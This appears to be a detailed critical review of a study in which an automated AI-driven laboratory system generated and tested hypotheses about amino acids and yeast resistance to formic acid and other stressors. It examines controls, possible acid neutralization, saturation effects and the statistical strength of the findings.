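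The formula also explains why formate builds up inside cells. Uncharged molecules flow in until their concentration is equal on both sides of the membrane, but most turn into formate once inside, so more keep entering. If a cell held its interior at pH 6.5 in a medium at pH 4.5, the combined concentration of formic acid and formate could reach 85 times that outside. In a medium at pH 5.5, the limit would be about 10 times. Real cells stay below these limits because they become more acidic and break down some of the formate.

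The medium also becomes more acidic as the culture grows, because yeast that uses ammonium as its nitrogen source releases hydrogen ions. At pH 3, about 85% of the formic acid would be uncharged. A substance that slows this acidification could protect the yeast without entering the cells.

### Glutamate helped instead of harming

The prediction was based on the higher glutamate levels in strains sensitive to formic acid, and the robots could test it without reversing it. According to the chart in Brunnsåker's thesis, the plate combined 10 mM formic acid with 1 or 10 mM glutamate.

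Brunnsåker and colleagues found a positive interaction of 9.5% per mM (p < 0.001), which compounds to 148% at 10 mM. Glutamate alone would have had to lower growth by about 8.7% per mM to cancel this benefit. It slightly raised growth when used alone in the spermine experiment, so the acid-treated yeast very probably grew better with glutamate than without.

The negative control had a much larger interaction, 486% at 10 mM (p < 0.001), so growth was 5.9 times what the separate effects would give. The group writes that the control almost cancelled the effect of the acid. If the control by itself made little difference to growth, formic acid alone must have cut growth to about 17% of normal or less, because 5.9 times 17% is 100%. By the same reasoning, yeast with formic acid and 10 mM glutamate would have reached at most about 42% of normal.

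These percentages are large partly because the yeast grew so little in the acid alone. Cells exposed to a weak acid often need hours to restore their internal pH before they start dividing. In a 20-hour experiment, a culture that starts growing after 8 hours has a much larger area under its growth curve than one that starts after 15 hours, even if both then grow at the same speed. A modest drop in the amount of acid entering the cells could therefore multiply the measured growth several times.

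The group's summary table reverses the signs for hypothesis 3, listing a predicted increase in resistance and an observed decrease. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes a positive interaction, contrary to the prediction.

The group found no clear rise in glutamate inside the cells, so the experiment doesn't show whether high levels there affect resistance. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that a substance the cells make from glutamate was probably responsible, as they do for spermine. They also acknowledge that the effect was not specific to glutamate, since the control had a larger effect.

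Earlier work had linked glutamate to formic acid tolerance. The group cites a 2022 study by Zeng and colleagues, who measured metabolites in yeast under formic acid stress, as reporting that glutamate has a role in "modulating tolerance", which could mean either increasing or decreasing it.

### Was the control alanine or arginine?

In the text of the journal paper, the negative control for hypothesis 3 is alanine. In the thesis, the chart for the same experiment has arginine as the control, both in the labels for its effects and in the descriptions of the culture groups, but one entry in the chart's key is for formic acid with alanine.

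The chart points to arginine, because most of its labels agree. The one mention of alanine could be left over from the chart for spermine, where the control was 10 mM alanine. The journal text could contain a similar mistake, since alanine was the control in four other experiments. But the journal paper came later and was peer reviewed, so the authors may have corrected a mistake in the thesis.

The lactic acid experiment provides some indirect evidence against the idea that alanine protects yeast from formic acid. Lactic acid has a pKa of about 3.9, close to that of formic acid, and it also makes cells more acidic. If alanine protected yeast against acids in general, 20 mM of it should have helped, but the only significant effect the group reports for alanine in that experiment was harmful. Alanine could still protect yeast from something specific to formic acid, such as the block on respiration.

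Brunnsåker and colleagues' published data could probably settle the question. If the control cultures received 10 mM arginine, they should contain much more of it than the other cultures on that plate, as the arginine-fed cells did in the caffeine experiment. The liquid-handling robot's instructions would provide another check, because they specify the stock solution for each well.

### Could the control have neutralized the acid?

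Suppliers commonly sell arginine as a free base or a hydrochloride. The base takes up hydrogen ions, and 10 mM of it can neutralize 10 mM formic acid. The hydrochloride already carries an extra hydrogen ion, so it would hardly change the pH.

The table shows how different amino acids, each at 10 mM, affect 10 mM formic acid in pure water. The effects are calculated from standard pKa values.

| Addition to 10 mM formic acid | pH | Uncharged formic acid |
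|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9 | 8.8 mM |
| Alanine | 3.2 | 8.0 mM |
| Glutamate, as its sodium salt | 4.0 | 3.6 mM |
| Arginine, as the free base | 6.4 | 0.02 mM |

The differences would be smaller in the yeast medium, because its phosphate and sulphate take up some of the hydrogen ions. Equal amounts of arginine base and formic acid would leave the medium near its starting pH, which is typically about 5.5 for this type of medium. At that pH, 0.17 mM of the formic acid is uncharged, which would still be far less than with formic acid alone.

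Neutralization could explain both results if the control was arginine. Arginine free base would remove most of the uncharged acid and almost cancel the acid's effect, while sodium glutamate would remove some of it and help less. If the control was alanine, its effect must have another cause, because alanine would leave most of the uncharged acid in place.

This explanation is an inference, and it depends on the identity of the control and the form of the chemicals. It requires that the arginine was the free base and that the laboratory did not adjust the pH after adding formic acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues write in the main text that they dissolved the chemicals in purified water, and they mention no buffer or pH adjustment. The explanation also requires that the glutamate was a salt, because glutamic acid would make the medium slightly more acidic. A salt is plausible because glutamic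 acid dissolves poorly in water, which makes a concentrated stock hard to prepare.

If the stock was arginine base, it could also have affected the caffeine and lithium experiments by making the medium less acidic. Both used arginine as the supplement, probably from the same stock. The amount of uncharged caffeine would not change, because caffeine stays uncharged across this pH range. But yeast grows differently at different pH values, and alanine could not control for that.

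Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the pH of the medium for each group of cultures before adding yeast. They could also repeat the experiment with arginine hydrochloride, or replace the arginine with enough potassium hydroxide to produce the same pH. If potassium hydroxide protected the yeast as well as arginine did, the protection would not require an amino acid.

### From glutamate to aminoadipate

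In refinement, the system uses data from one experiment to form the next hypothesis. *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* calls this a "proof-of-concept" in its abstract. Of the nine hypotheses, only the one about aminoadipate came from refinement.

The software used the cultures that had received formic acid. These came in four groups of ten: formic acid alone, with 1 mM glutamate, with 10 mM glutamate and with the negative control. That made about 40 cultures before outliers were removed. For each culture, the software had one number for growth and a list of signals from the mass spectrometer.

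Before analysing the signals, the software discarded compounds that were no stronger than in blank samples and those missing from more than a third of the samples. It filled the remaining gaps with estimates. A well with five times as many cells tends to give stronger signals for every compound, so the software also corrected for the number of cells in order to compare their make-up. For each sample, it divided each compound's signal by the signal for the same compound in the reference samples, took the median of these ratios, and divided all the sample's signals by that median.

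The software then fitted an elastic net, the type of regression also used for the 1,933 hypotheses, to predict growth in formic acid from the levels of many compounds inside the cells. It fitted the model repeatedly on different parts of the data and ranked the compounds by the average size of their coefficients.

Ranking coefficients by size ignores their sign, so a compound linked to poor growth can rank as high as one linked to good growth. Aminoadipate's coefficient was presumably positive, because the new hypothesis was that more aminoadipate would increase resistance. Compounds that the laboratory did not have in stock may have ranked higher, and they could be better candidates for protecting yeast.

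The software combined aminoadipate with the experiment's recorded conditions to form a new logic program, which is why hypothesis 8 specifies 10 mM formic acid. This program went back to the start of the process, and the language model planned an experiment for it as it had for the others.

This method avoids several weaknesses of the original hypotheses. The growth and metabolite measurements came from the same cultures, which all had the same genes and were under formic acid stress. The search could also include any compound the mass spectrometer detected reliably, not just the amino acids found in proteins.

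Glutamate and aminoadipate are also directly linked in yeast metabolism, because yeast making lysine produces aminoadipate by transferring a nitrogen-containing group from glutamate to another molecule. Extra glutamate might therefore increase the supply of aminoadipate. That would fit the group's suggestion that a substance made using glutamate protected the yeast, though the regression did not use information about this link.

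In the refinement step, the software would have fitted the same regression if the prediction had been right and glutamate had made the yeast more sensitive. The failed prediction did not change the 735 logic programs or their weights. Brunnsåker acknowledges in the thesis that the system underuses feedback from its experiments and "does not explicitly update its own models". A system that learned from the result might have lowered its confidence in other hypotheses from the same formic acid program, such as the one about proline.

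### Which experiment supplied the data?

The journal paper is inconsistent about where the data for the refinement came from. Brunnsåker and colleagues write in the main text that they used the data from hypothesis 3, but in the note to their summary table and the caption of the ranking chart, they name hypothesis 4. In both the main text and that caption, they also refer readers to the chart for glutamate and spermine, which belongs to hypothesis 2.

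Only hypothesis 3 fits the description of the method. The regression predicted growth in cultures with formic acid, and the test of hypothesis 3 was the only experiment before the one on aminoadipate to include it. Hypothesis 2 concerned spermine, and hypothesis 4 concerned glutamine and acetic acid. The hypotheses may have been renumbered during revision without every reference being updated.

### Why a high rank is weak evidence

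The regression used about 40 cultures, but these covered only four combinations of chemicals. Growth differed greatly between the four groups, especially between the control and the rest. Any compound whose level happened to be much higher or lower in the control cultures would therefore help predict growth, even if it had no effect on resistance.

Cross-validation does not necessarily solve this problem. If the software divided the cultures at random, each group would usually appear in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to check it. A model could then predict growth well just by identifying which supplement a culture had received. A stricter test would leave out a whole group, such as all the control cultures, and check whether a model fitted to the other three groups could predict their growth. Researchers could also look for the link within each group, where every culture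 received the same chemicals.

The ranking also gives a clue about which compound was the control. If the control was arginine, the best-growing cultures probably contained far more arginine than the others, so arginine should have been one of the strongest predictors of growth. The laboratory had arginine in stock, yet the system chose aminoadipate. This counts somewhat against arginine as the control, unless the software excluded compounds already in the experiment or the regression gave most of the weight to related compounds. The same argument applies less strongly to alanine, because such a small molecule can be harder for the mass spectrometer to detect reliably.

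Even a link within each group would not show that aminoadipate protects yeast. The robots took the samples after 20 hours, when some cultures had grown well and others had barely grown. Fast-growing cells need more lysine for their proteins, so they may make more aminoadipate, which is an intermediate in lysine production. High aminoadipate would then be a result of good growth rather than its cause. Correcting for the number of cells cannot remove this effect, because each fast-growing cell would contain more aminoadipate. To find out whether aminoadipate could improve growth, the robots had to add it to yeast exposed to formic acid.

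## Does aminoadipate protect yeast from formic acid?

Aminoadipate probably does not protect yeast from formic acid in the ordinary sense. Brunnsåker and colleagues found that the two together did less damage to yeast than their separate effects would predict, with an interaction of +7% for each mM of aminoadipate (p < 0.05). But aminoadipate is highly toxic by itself, so yeast in formic acid probably grew even less when the medium contained aminoadipate.

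### How yeast makes aminoadipate

Aminoadipate closely resembles glutamate. Both have an acid group at each end of a short carbon chain, but aminoadipate's chain is one carbon longer. Yeast makes aminoadipate about halfway through the pathway that produces lysine. Nishida (2012), in *Comparative Analyses of Homocitrate Synthase Genes of Ascomycetous Yeasts*, lists the enzymes of this pathway, which fungi share with only a few other organisms. Plants and most bacteria make lysine differently, and animals cannot make it.

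The route starts from 2-oxoglutarate, a five-carbon acid that cells produce when they break down sugar. The table gives the reactions as Jastrzębowska and Gabriel (2014) describe them in *Inhibitors of amino acids biosynthesis as antifungal agents*.

| Step | Enzyme | Reaction | Uses glutamate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lys20 or Lys21 | Adds two carbons to 2-oxoglutarate, making homocitrate | No |
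| 2 | Lys4 | Rearranges homocitrate into homoisocitrate | No |
| 3 | Lys12 | Removes hydrogen and carbon dioxide, leaving 2-oxoadipate | No |
| 4 | An aminotransferase, possibly Aro8 | Moves an amino group to 2-oxoadipate, making aminoadipate | Yes |
| 5 | Lys2, after Lys5 has activated it | Turns aminoadipate into aminoadipate semialdehyde | No |
| 6 | Lys9 | Joins the semialdehyde to glutamate, making saccharopine | Yes |
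| 7 | Lys1 | Splits saccharopine into lysine and 2-oxoglutarate | No |

In step 4, glutamate loses its amino group, which contains its nitrogen, and becomes 2-oxoglutarate. In step 6, Lys9 attaches a whole glutamate molecule, and in step 7, Lys1 removes that molecule's carbon chain but leaves its nitrogen. Both nitrogen atoms in lysine therefore come from glutamate.

The enzyme for step 4 is the least certain. Jastrzębowska and Gabriel put question marks beside both candidates, Aro8 and Yer152c. King's first robot scientist, Adam, worked on the same problem. Step 4 can run backwards, so aminoadipate can supply nitrogen for new glutamate.

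### Why aminoadipate is toxic

Normal yeast constantly makes small amounts of aminoadipate without harm, but a large amount in the medium stops the yeast from growing. The usual explanation is that Lys2 turns the extra aminoadipate into semialdehyde faster than Lys9 can use the semialdehyde. This is an aldehyde, a reactive type of chemical that can damage proteins.

The main evidence is that mutant yeast without a working Lys2, which cannot make the semialdehyde, grows on amounts of aminoadipate that stop normal yeast from growing. Yeast without Lys5 does too, because Lys5 attaches a chemical group that Lys2 needs to work. These mutants can even use aminoadipate as their main source of nitrogen, probably by running step 4 backwards. They cannot make lysine, so the medium has to contain some.

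Geneticists have used this difference since the late 1970s to find *lys2* and *lys5* mutants. They spread many cells on a medium that contains a little lysine and about 0.2% aminoadipate (roughly 12 mM) as the main nitrogen source. Normal cells do not grow, but the rare cells that have lost Lys2 or Lys5 form colonies. Most of these are *lys2* mutants. To identify them, geneticists can cross each one with a known *lys2* strain. If the offspring still need lysine, both parents had a defect in *LYS2*.

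A few of the colonies do not need added lysine. Their Lys2 seems to work well enough to make lysine but too slowly to poison the cell, which suggests that the harm depends on how much aminoadipate the enzyme converts.

The Chalmers yeast could make its own lysine, so it had working copies of both Lys2 and Lys5, and a yeast geneticist would have expected aminoadipate to harm it. The main uncertainty was the ammonium in the Chalmers medium, which the selection medium lacks. Yeast with plenty of ammonium often takes up less of other nitrogen compounds, so the ammonium could have made aminoadipate less harmful. In the experiment, aminoadipate was still highly toxic.

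### What the robots tested

Hypothesis 8 was that more aminoadipate inside the cell would make yeast more resistant to 10 mM formic acid. The robots added aminoadipate to cultures with and without the acid, and used proline as the negative control.

The paper's main text does not give the aminoadipate doses. The highest was probably between 5 and 20 mM, the range of control doses the group reports for its other experiments.

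The refinement step had searched for a compound that might explain resistance to formic acid better than glutamate did. The compound it produced, aminoadipate, has a smaller interaction with the acid (+7% per mM, compared with the +9.5% per mM the group had already found for glutamate), and the statistical evidence is weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001). Aminoadipate is also far more toxic, so glutamate would be the better choice for keeping yeast growing in formic acid.

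Brunnsåker and colleagues counted the effect as specific to aminoadipate because proline did not produce a similar one. Proline was an odd control, though, because the software normally picks an amino acid that the regression does not link to the trait, and the original regression did link proline to formic acid. Hypothesis 9 was that proline would make yeast more sensitive to the acid. The software may have used the newer regression from the refinement step, where proline's coefficient could have been zero. If proline had made the acid more harmful, aminoadipate would have looked more protective by comparison, but the data show no such effect.

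### Was it a rescue?

Aminoadipate would protect yeast from formic acid only if yeast in the acid grew better with it than without it. With an interaction of +7% per mM, this can happen only if aminoadipate alone lowers growth by less than about 6.5% per mM.

The main text describes aminoadipate and formic acid as "independently highly toxic" but does not give the size of aminoadipate's effect alone. The table shows how large that effect could be before it ruled out any protection from formic acid.

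| Highest aminoadipate dose | Total interaction | Largest loss from aminoadipate alone that still allows a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mM | +7% | 7% |
| 5 mM | +40% | 29% |
| 10 mM | +97% | 49% |
| 20 mM | +287% | 74% |

At 10 mM or less, aminoadipate could rescue the yeast only if they kept more than half of their normal growth, which is hard to reconcile with "highly toxic". In the same paper, the group calls a 53.4% loss of growth from caffeine "an inhibitory effect" and writes that lithium "severely reduced" growth when the loss was 84.6%. If "highly toxic" means a loss between these two or larger, aminoadipate made the acid-treated yeast grow less at any dose up to 10 mM. But at 20 mM, a loss of 60% or 70% would still allow a rescue.

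For example, suppose 10 mM aminoadipate alone reduced growth to 30% of normal. In the glutamate experiment, formic acid alone probably reduced it to about 17% or less. If the two effects were independent, yeast given both chemicals would grow 5% as much as normal. The interaction would raise this to 10%, which is twice the expected growth but much less than the 17% with formic acid alone.

The group lists all the model's coefficients in a supplementary table. The coefficient for aminoadipate alone would show whether the model is consistent with aminoadipate protecting yeast from formic acid. The interaction's confidence interval also matters, because the interaction was only modestly significant.

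The growth data also cannot distinguish between aminoadipate protecting yeast from formic acid and formic acid making aminoadipate less poisonous. The +7% per mM interaction fits both equally well, because an interaction has no direction.

Brunnsåker's description of the finding in the thesis, "an association between aminoadipate and formic acid stress", is closest to the evidence. Gower calls it a partial rescue, as does the group in the journal paper's abstract. In the paper's discussion, the group makes the stronger claim that aminoadipate "confers resistance" to the acid.

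### Could saturation explain the interaction?

Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that the result "might be subject to saturation effects" because both chemicals are so toxic. Once one of them has nearly stopped growth, the other can reduce it only slightly further, so the combination looks milder than expected even if neither chemical weakens the other's effect.

The group's way of measuring growth makes this problem worse. A culture starts with some cells, which make the liquid slightly cloudy even if they never divide. The area under the growth curve (AUC) therefore cannot fall to zero unless cells break apart or clump together. The model has no such lower limit, because multiplying small numbers can keep producing smaller ones.

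Suppose the starting cells alone would produce 5% of the normal AUC over 20 hours. Formic acid alone reduces AUC to 15% of normal and aminoadipate alone reduces it to 17%, so the model predicts 2.6% with both. If yeast given both did not grow at all, its AUC would still be 5%, about twice the prediction. At a dose of 10 mM, the model's interaction term would then be +7% per mM, the same as the published figure. These numbers are illustrative and the real ones may differ, but they show that aminoadipate could appear to rescue yeast that had not grown at all.

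The logarithm in the model adds to the problem because it makes a difference between 2.6% and 5% of normal growth count as much as one between 26% and 50%, although a small error in subtracting the background could cause the first. Lower doses would avoid most of this problem. If each chemical left about 60% of normal growth, the expected result with both would be 36%, far enough from zero to show a change in either direction.

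### Did aminoadipate build up inside the cells?

In Brunnsåker and colleagues' summary table, hypothesis 8 has a plus sign for the predicted change in accumulation and a minus sign for the observed change. Taken literally, the minus sign means that adding aminoadipate to the medium lowered the amount inside the cells. They don't mention a drop in the main text, and they name only hypotheses 2 to 4 as cases where the accumulation step failed.

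The minus sign may be a mistake, since the table's entries for hypotheses 3 and 4 also conflict with the text. Hypothesis 8, as the group worded it, was that more aminoadipate inside the cell leads to more resistance. If the sign is correct, the cells contained less aminoadipate, so the experiment does not support the hypothesis.

The amount of aminoadipate in the cells may really have fallen. The group checked for accumulation only in cultures without formic acid, where aminoadipate had badly poisoned the yeast. The robots took the samples after 20 hours, by which time the cells could have used up or expelled much of what they had absorbed. Any extra lysine the cells made from it would also have slowed step 1 and reduced their own production of aminoadipate.

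Some of the signal attributed to aminoadipate may also have come from O-acetylhomoserine, which many fungi make on the way to methionine. The two compounds contain the same atoms, so their masses are identical. The mass spectrometer would have to distinguish them mainly by how they move through a gas, which can be hard with molecules of such similar size. If much of the signal came from O-acetylhomoserine, the signal could have fallen in poisoned cells even while aminoadipate rose.

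Such a mix-up would also weaken the original reason for testing aminoadipate, because the ranking in the refinement step relied on the same kind of signal. Running pure samples of both compounds through the instrument would show whether it can distinguish them.

### Other possible explanations

Nobody has tested why the combination was less harmful than expected. Apart from saturation, the simplest possibility is that aminoadipate neutralized some of the formic acid, as glutamate may have done. Aminoadipate's second acid group has almost the same strength as glutamate's, so equal amounts of their salts would take up about the same number of hydrogen ions. Proline would take up very few.

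This would explain why glutamate and aminoadipate had similar interactions (+9.5% and +7% per mM) and why proline had no clear effect. It would also fit the much larger effect of the control in the glutamate experiment, if that control was arginine in its base form. The control is less likely to have been alanine, which, like proline, has no net charge and neutralizes little acid.

As with glutamate, this explanation holds only if the aminoadipate was a salt, which is plausible because geneticists usually neutralize their aminoadipate stock solutions with potassium hydroxide.

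Another possibility is that aminoadipate helped the cells make lysine. Formate blocks respiration, which can increase the production of harmful oxygen compounds. These easily damage enzymes that contain clusters of iron and sulphur, such as Lys4. Aminoadipate enters the lysine pathway after Lys4, so it could keep lysine production going. If so, lysine itself should work at least as well, without aminoadipate's toxicity. Jastrzębowska and Gabriel describe a similar test with a chemical that blocks Lys12. Adding 5 mM lysine restored fungal growth in a minimal medium, which indicated that the chemical had harmed the fungi by stopping lysine production.

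Cells save NADPH by harvesting lysine, which may explain the sucrose result, but this saving is a less likely explanation here. Cells that import aminoadipate still need Lys2 and Lys9 to turn it into lysine, and both enzymes use NADPH.

Aminoadipate could also have supplied nitrogen for glutamate through step 4 in reverse. This would connect the result to the earlier finding that glutamate made formic acid less harmful. But the medium contained plenty of ammonium, from which yeast readily makes glutamate, so the extra nitrogen may have made little difference.

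Finally, formic acid may have made aminoadipate less poisonous. Less aminoadipate might enter the cell, because many amino acids enter together with hydrogen ions, and formic acid makes the inside of the cell more acidic, which weakens the force that drives those ions inwards. The two probably do not compete directly for the same importer, because uncharged formic acid crosses the membrane without one. Cells might also turn less aminoadipate into the toxic semialdehyde, because Lys2 needs energy from ATP, which acid-stressed cells use to pump out hydrogen ions.

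### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could grow yeast with many combinations of formic acid and aminoadipate, starting from doses that barely slow growth. They would need to run the experiment once without adjusting the pH and once with every culture at the same pH. They should also include a strain that lacks Lys2 and so cannot turn aminoadipate into semialdehyde or lysine. That strain would need lysine added to all its cultures.

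The explanations predict different interactions:

| Explanation | Normal yeast, mild doses, pH not adjusted | Normal yeast, mild doses, same pH | Yeast without Lys2, same pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | None | None | None |
| Neutralized acid | Positive | None | None |
| More lysine | Positive | Positive | None |
| More glutamate | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Less poisoning by aminoadipate | Positive | Positive | None |

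Two of the rows are identical, but the rescue test can distinguish between their explanations. If aminoadipate helps by supplying lysine, acid-treated yeast should grow better with some dose of it than without it, and lysine should have the same effect. If formic acid only makes aminoadipate less poisonous, no dose should improve the growth of acid-treated yeast.

The strain without Lys2 would also be the clearest test of the group's claim. Aminoadipate should do that strain little harm, so any protection from formic acid would show up directly as better growth.

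### Hypothesis 9 and the stored data

The proline cultures also served as a test of hypothesis 9. Before planning a new experiment, the software checked the group's database for relevant results.

To make such a search possible, the group stored hypotheses and results in the same vocabulary. The existing vocabulary for yeast traits could only describe how a mutant differs from ordinary yeast, so the group extended it to describe differences between any two "organism states", such as yeast with more or less proline inside. A hypothesis links one change to another, in this case more proline to less resistance.

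The software first queried the database to check whether it held relevant data. If it hadn't, the system would have planned a new experiment. It did, so a second query retrieved data on the cultures that had received proline, formic acid or both in the aminoadipate experiment. These cultures showed no decrease in resistance, and the group gave the hypothesis a lower priority for testing. Using existing data saved a plate of up to 80 cultures and a 20-hour run.

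Gower writes, fairly, that the stored data could "partially assess" the hypothesis. The group's summary table lists both the change in proline inside the cells and its effect on resistance as inconclusive. If proline did not build up, the experiment could not show what a build-up would do. Proline did rise inside cells in the lactic acid experiment, so a different dose might have given a clearer test.

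Saturation is a problem for this result too. Proline was predicted to make formic acid more harmful, but 10 mM of the acid had already stopped most of the growth, so a further reduction would be hard to detect. A dose that left about half of normal growth would have been much more informative, but the database could only return conditions that the robots had already tested.

That limit also applies to most of the other hypotheses. The stored experiments cover 52 combinations of nutrients and stressors, but only seven stressors, each at a single dose. The system would still need a new experiment to test a hypothesis about any other chemical.

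## How well supported are the findings as a whole?

The evidence is strong for arginine and caffeine, fairly good for glutamate and spermine, and weak for aminoadipate and formic acid. Each of these results comes from a single run, and nobody outside the group seems to have repeated any of them. The result for lysine in concentrated sugar, where the prediction was wrong, has better statistical support than two of the three main findings.

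### How many hypotheses passed?

The table shows how Brunnsåker and colleagues judged each hypothesis on their three criteria, and includes the interaction p-value where the main text gives one.

| Hypothesis | Built up in cells | Resistance as predicted | Specific | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: arginine, caffeine | Yes | Yes | Yes | < 0.001 |
| 2: glutamate, spermine | Unclear | Yes | Yes | < 0.01 |
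| 3: glutamate, formic acid | Unclear | Opposite | No | < 0.001 |
| 4: glutamine, acetic acid | Yes (text: no) | Opposite | No | < 0.05 |
| 5: lysine, 30% sucrose | Yes | Opposite | Yes | < 0.001 |
| 6: arginine, lithium | Yes | Unclear | No | Not given |
| 7: proline, lactic acid | Yes | Unclear | No | Not given |
| 8: aminoadipate, formic acid | Opposite | Yes | Yes | < 0.05 |
| 9: proline, formic acid | Unclear | Unclear | No | Not given |

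Resistance changed as predicted for three of the nine hypotheses, and only hypothesis 1 met all three criteria. The group's formal definition of a hypothesis also includes an optional, stricter test of specificity, which requires that the negative control not produce the predicted effect. Alanine, the negative control for hypothesis 1, did make yeast more sensitive to caffeine, though less than arginine did, so none of the nine hypotheses would pass if that test were applied.

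Six of the eight new experiments produced a clear interaction. The predicted direction was right in three of those six, which is no better than guessing. Without aminoadipate, whose hypothesis came from refinement, it was right in two of five. Six results are too few to show that the system does no better than chance, because with three right out of six, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

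The software normally chose the negative controls because they had no link to the stressor in the regression. These controls interacted significantly with the stressor in six of the eight experiments, or seven if alanine's effect in the lactic acid experiment was an interaction. The supplements did so in six. Amino acids that the regression linked to the stressor therefore interacted with it no more often than the others did.

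Several millimoles per litre of almost any amino acid can probably change how yeast copes with a harmful chemical, so an interaction can be real without being good evidence for the hypothesis that led to the experiment. This matters more for judging the AI system than the yeast biology, because lysine's effect on sugar-stressed yeast is just as interesting to a biologist whether or not a computer predicted it.

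### The other 1,925 hypotheses

The group assessed eight hypotheses from the original pool, and two came out in the predicted direction. Applying that rate to the remaining 1,925 would give about 480 correct predictions, but the 95% confidence interval for two out of eight runs from 3% to 65%, or from about 60 to 1,250 hypotheses. Even this range assumes that the eight were chosen at random, whereas the group favoured hypotheses with large weights and needed chemicals that were safe and in stock.

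If a larger weight means a better prediction, the untested hypotheses should be less accurate than the tested ones. The experiments can't show whether weight and accuracy are related in this way, because the group did not test a comparable set of hypotheses with small weights.

Many of the untested pairs would probably show some interaction in an experiment like this one, but there is no evidence yet that the predicted direction would usually be right. An association can still be real when the prediction based on it is wrong. For example, strains that are sensitive to formic acid may well contain more glutamate, even though adding glutamate to normal yeast made the acid less harmful.

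The group could measure how reliable the predictions are by testing a random sample of them. It would need about 47 clear interactions for an 80% chance of telling a system that is right 70% of the time from one that guesses. At the rate so far, that would take about 63 plates, or seven and a half weeks of continuous growth.

Brunnsåker and colleagues do not claim a success rate for the whole pool of hypotheses. They write that a larger study would have to select its hypotheses strictly, to get as much information as possible from each run. Strict selection makes sense for finding new biology, but the results would still not show how good the unselected hypotheses are.

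### Correcting for several tests

If an interaction does not exist, a test with a threshold of p < 0.05 will still detect one about 5% of the time. Across eight such tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006.

The result for arginine and caffeine (p < 0.001) passes the correction for eight tests. It would still pass if we divided the threshold by 40 to account for all five effects in each of the eight plates' growth models. The results for glutamate with formic acid and lysine with sucrose also pass the correction for eight tests, but both contradicted their predictions.

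The reported p < 0.01 for glutamate and spermine is not precise enough to tell whether the result passes the Bonferroni correction. It does pass Holm's method, which protects equally well against false positives but relaxes the threshold step by step. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 8, the next below 0.05 ÷ 7, and so on. Three results have smaller p-values than this one, so its threshold is 0.05 ÷ 5, or 0.01.

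The aminoadipate result probably fails both the Bonferroni correction and Holm's method. The group's bar charts mark three significance levels: 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. If the text also gives the strictest level each result meets, "p < 0.05" means a value between 0.01 and 0.05. Any value in that range is too high for Bonferroni, and only a value of 0.017 or less could pass Holm's method. The exact value, which should be in the paper's supplement, would show whether the result passes either.

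Two steps in the analysis may also have made the p-values slightly too small. Removing outliers reduces the spread among the remaining cultures, by about 12% in bell-shaped data if the software used the stricter version of its rule. The bootstrap tends to underestimate uncertainty by about 5% when each group has only ten cultures. Together, these effects could turn a p-value of 0.07 into 0.03. That could matter for aminoadipate but hardly matters for arginine and caffeine.

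Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce the results as a whole. If none of the supplements interacted with its stressor, six or more of the eight results would be significant in only about one in 2.5 million such sets of experiments.

The main text doesn't mention any correction for multiple tests. The authors write that, "for now", they rely on the statistical analyses to decide whether a hypothesis is true. This puts a lot of weight on p-values that each come from one plate.

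### Ten cultures, one run

If the group's estimates were exactly right and somebody repeated the experiments under identical conditions, a result with an original p-value of 0.001 would reach p < 0.05 again about 91% of the time. The chance would be 73% for an original p-value of 0.01 and only 50% for 0.05. Arginine and caffeine would therefore have at least a 91% chance of reaching that threshold again, and aminoadipate between 50% and 73%. The real chances are lower, because a repeat on another day brings new sources of variation.

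The paper calls the ten cultures in each group "biological replicates". Many biologists reserve that term for cultures with separate origins, such as different colonies, and the main text does not explain how the researchers started the cultures. Cultures on the same plate were run on the same day, with the same instruments and probably with stock solutions from the same bottles.

Anything that slows every culture on the plate by the same percentage cancels out when the model calculates an interaction, but a mistake in one ingredient does not. People prepared the stock solutions by hand. If the caffeine stock had been twice as strong as intended, all 40 cultures with caffeine would have received a double dose, and the p-value could still have been very small.

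The mass spectrometer measured a rise in arginine, lysine and proline inside the cells that received them, which suggests that the bottles were not mixed up and the robots added the right compounds. It did not detect a clear rise in glutamate or aminoadipate, so two of the three main findings lack this check.

Anyone could use the published data to estimate how much growth varies from plate to plate. Eight plates of eight groups make 64, but the dataset has only 52 conditions, so 12 groups must repeat a condition from another plate. Seven of these are probably the untreated yeast, and another is yeast with formic acid alone. But no combination of a supplement and a stressor appears on two plates, so the data can't show how much the interactions themselves vary.

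Brunnsåker and colleagues argue that automation makes research more reproducible by reducing human error and recording every step. Their system should make an experiment easy to repeat, but they do not report repeating one. King co-wrote a 2022 paper on using a robot to test whether findings in cancer biology are reproducible.

### One strain, one medium and one control

All the experiments used the same laboratory strain in the same medium. Strains from breweries or vineyards may respond differently, and so may the same strain in a medium rich in amino acids. The ammonium in the medium is a particular concern because it affects both TORC1 and the uptake of other nitrogen compounds.

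In the thesis, Brunnsåker also says that the method depends on the unusually detailed records available for yeast and would probably give weaker results in a less studied organism.

The group judged specificity against only one other amino acid per experiment. A supplement with an average effect would beat a randomly chosen control half the time, and the supplements appeared specific in four of the eight experiments. Five controls would make a much better test, because an average supplement would beat all five only about 3% of the time. Growing the four extra controls with and without the stressor, with ten cultures per condition, would take one more plate.

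The Chalmers system's own checks could not replace better controls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, a review of AI agents that analyse biological data, warns that checking whether an analysis ran correctly does not show that the study design was appropriate. It adds that agreement among several agents does not replace independent biological validation. The plan for aminoadipate passed the system's checks, although its doses were so toxic that the Chalmers researchers warn of saturation.

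### Data, code and failed predictions

The group has published its data, code and prompts, along with the language model's replies, so other researchers can check the analysis without repeating the experiments. They could calculate exact p-values, test whether each supplement differed significantly from its control, or run the rescue test for aminoadipate.

About a third of the 976 mass spectrometer measurements were of reference samples. The instrument also measured pure solvent between blocks of samples, to detect traces of earlier ones. These checks are good safeguards for the data on what built up inside the cells. But all the main findings depend on the growth readings, which came from a different instrument that these checks do not cover.

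Brunnsåker writes in the thesis that mass spectrometry misses a large fraction of a cell's metabolites, so researchers who cannot detect a pathway's products may wrongly conclude that the pathway is inactive. For the same reason, failing to detect glutathione or a polyamine would not rule out the mechanisms that involve them.

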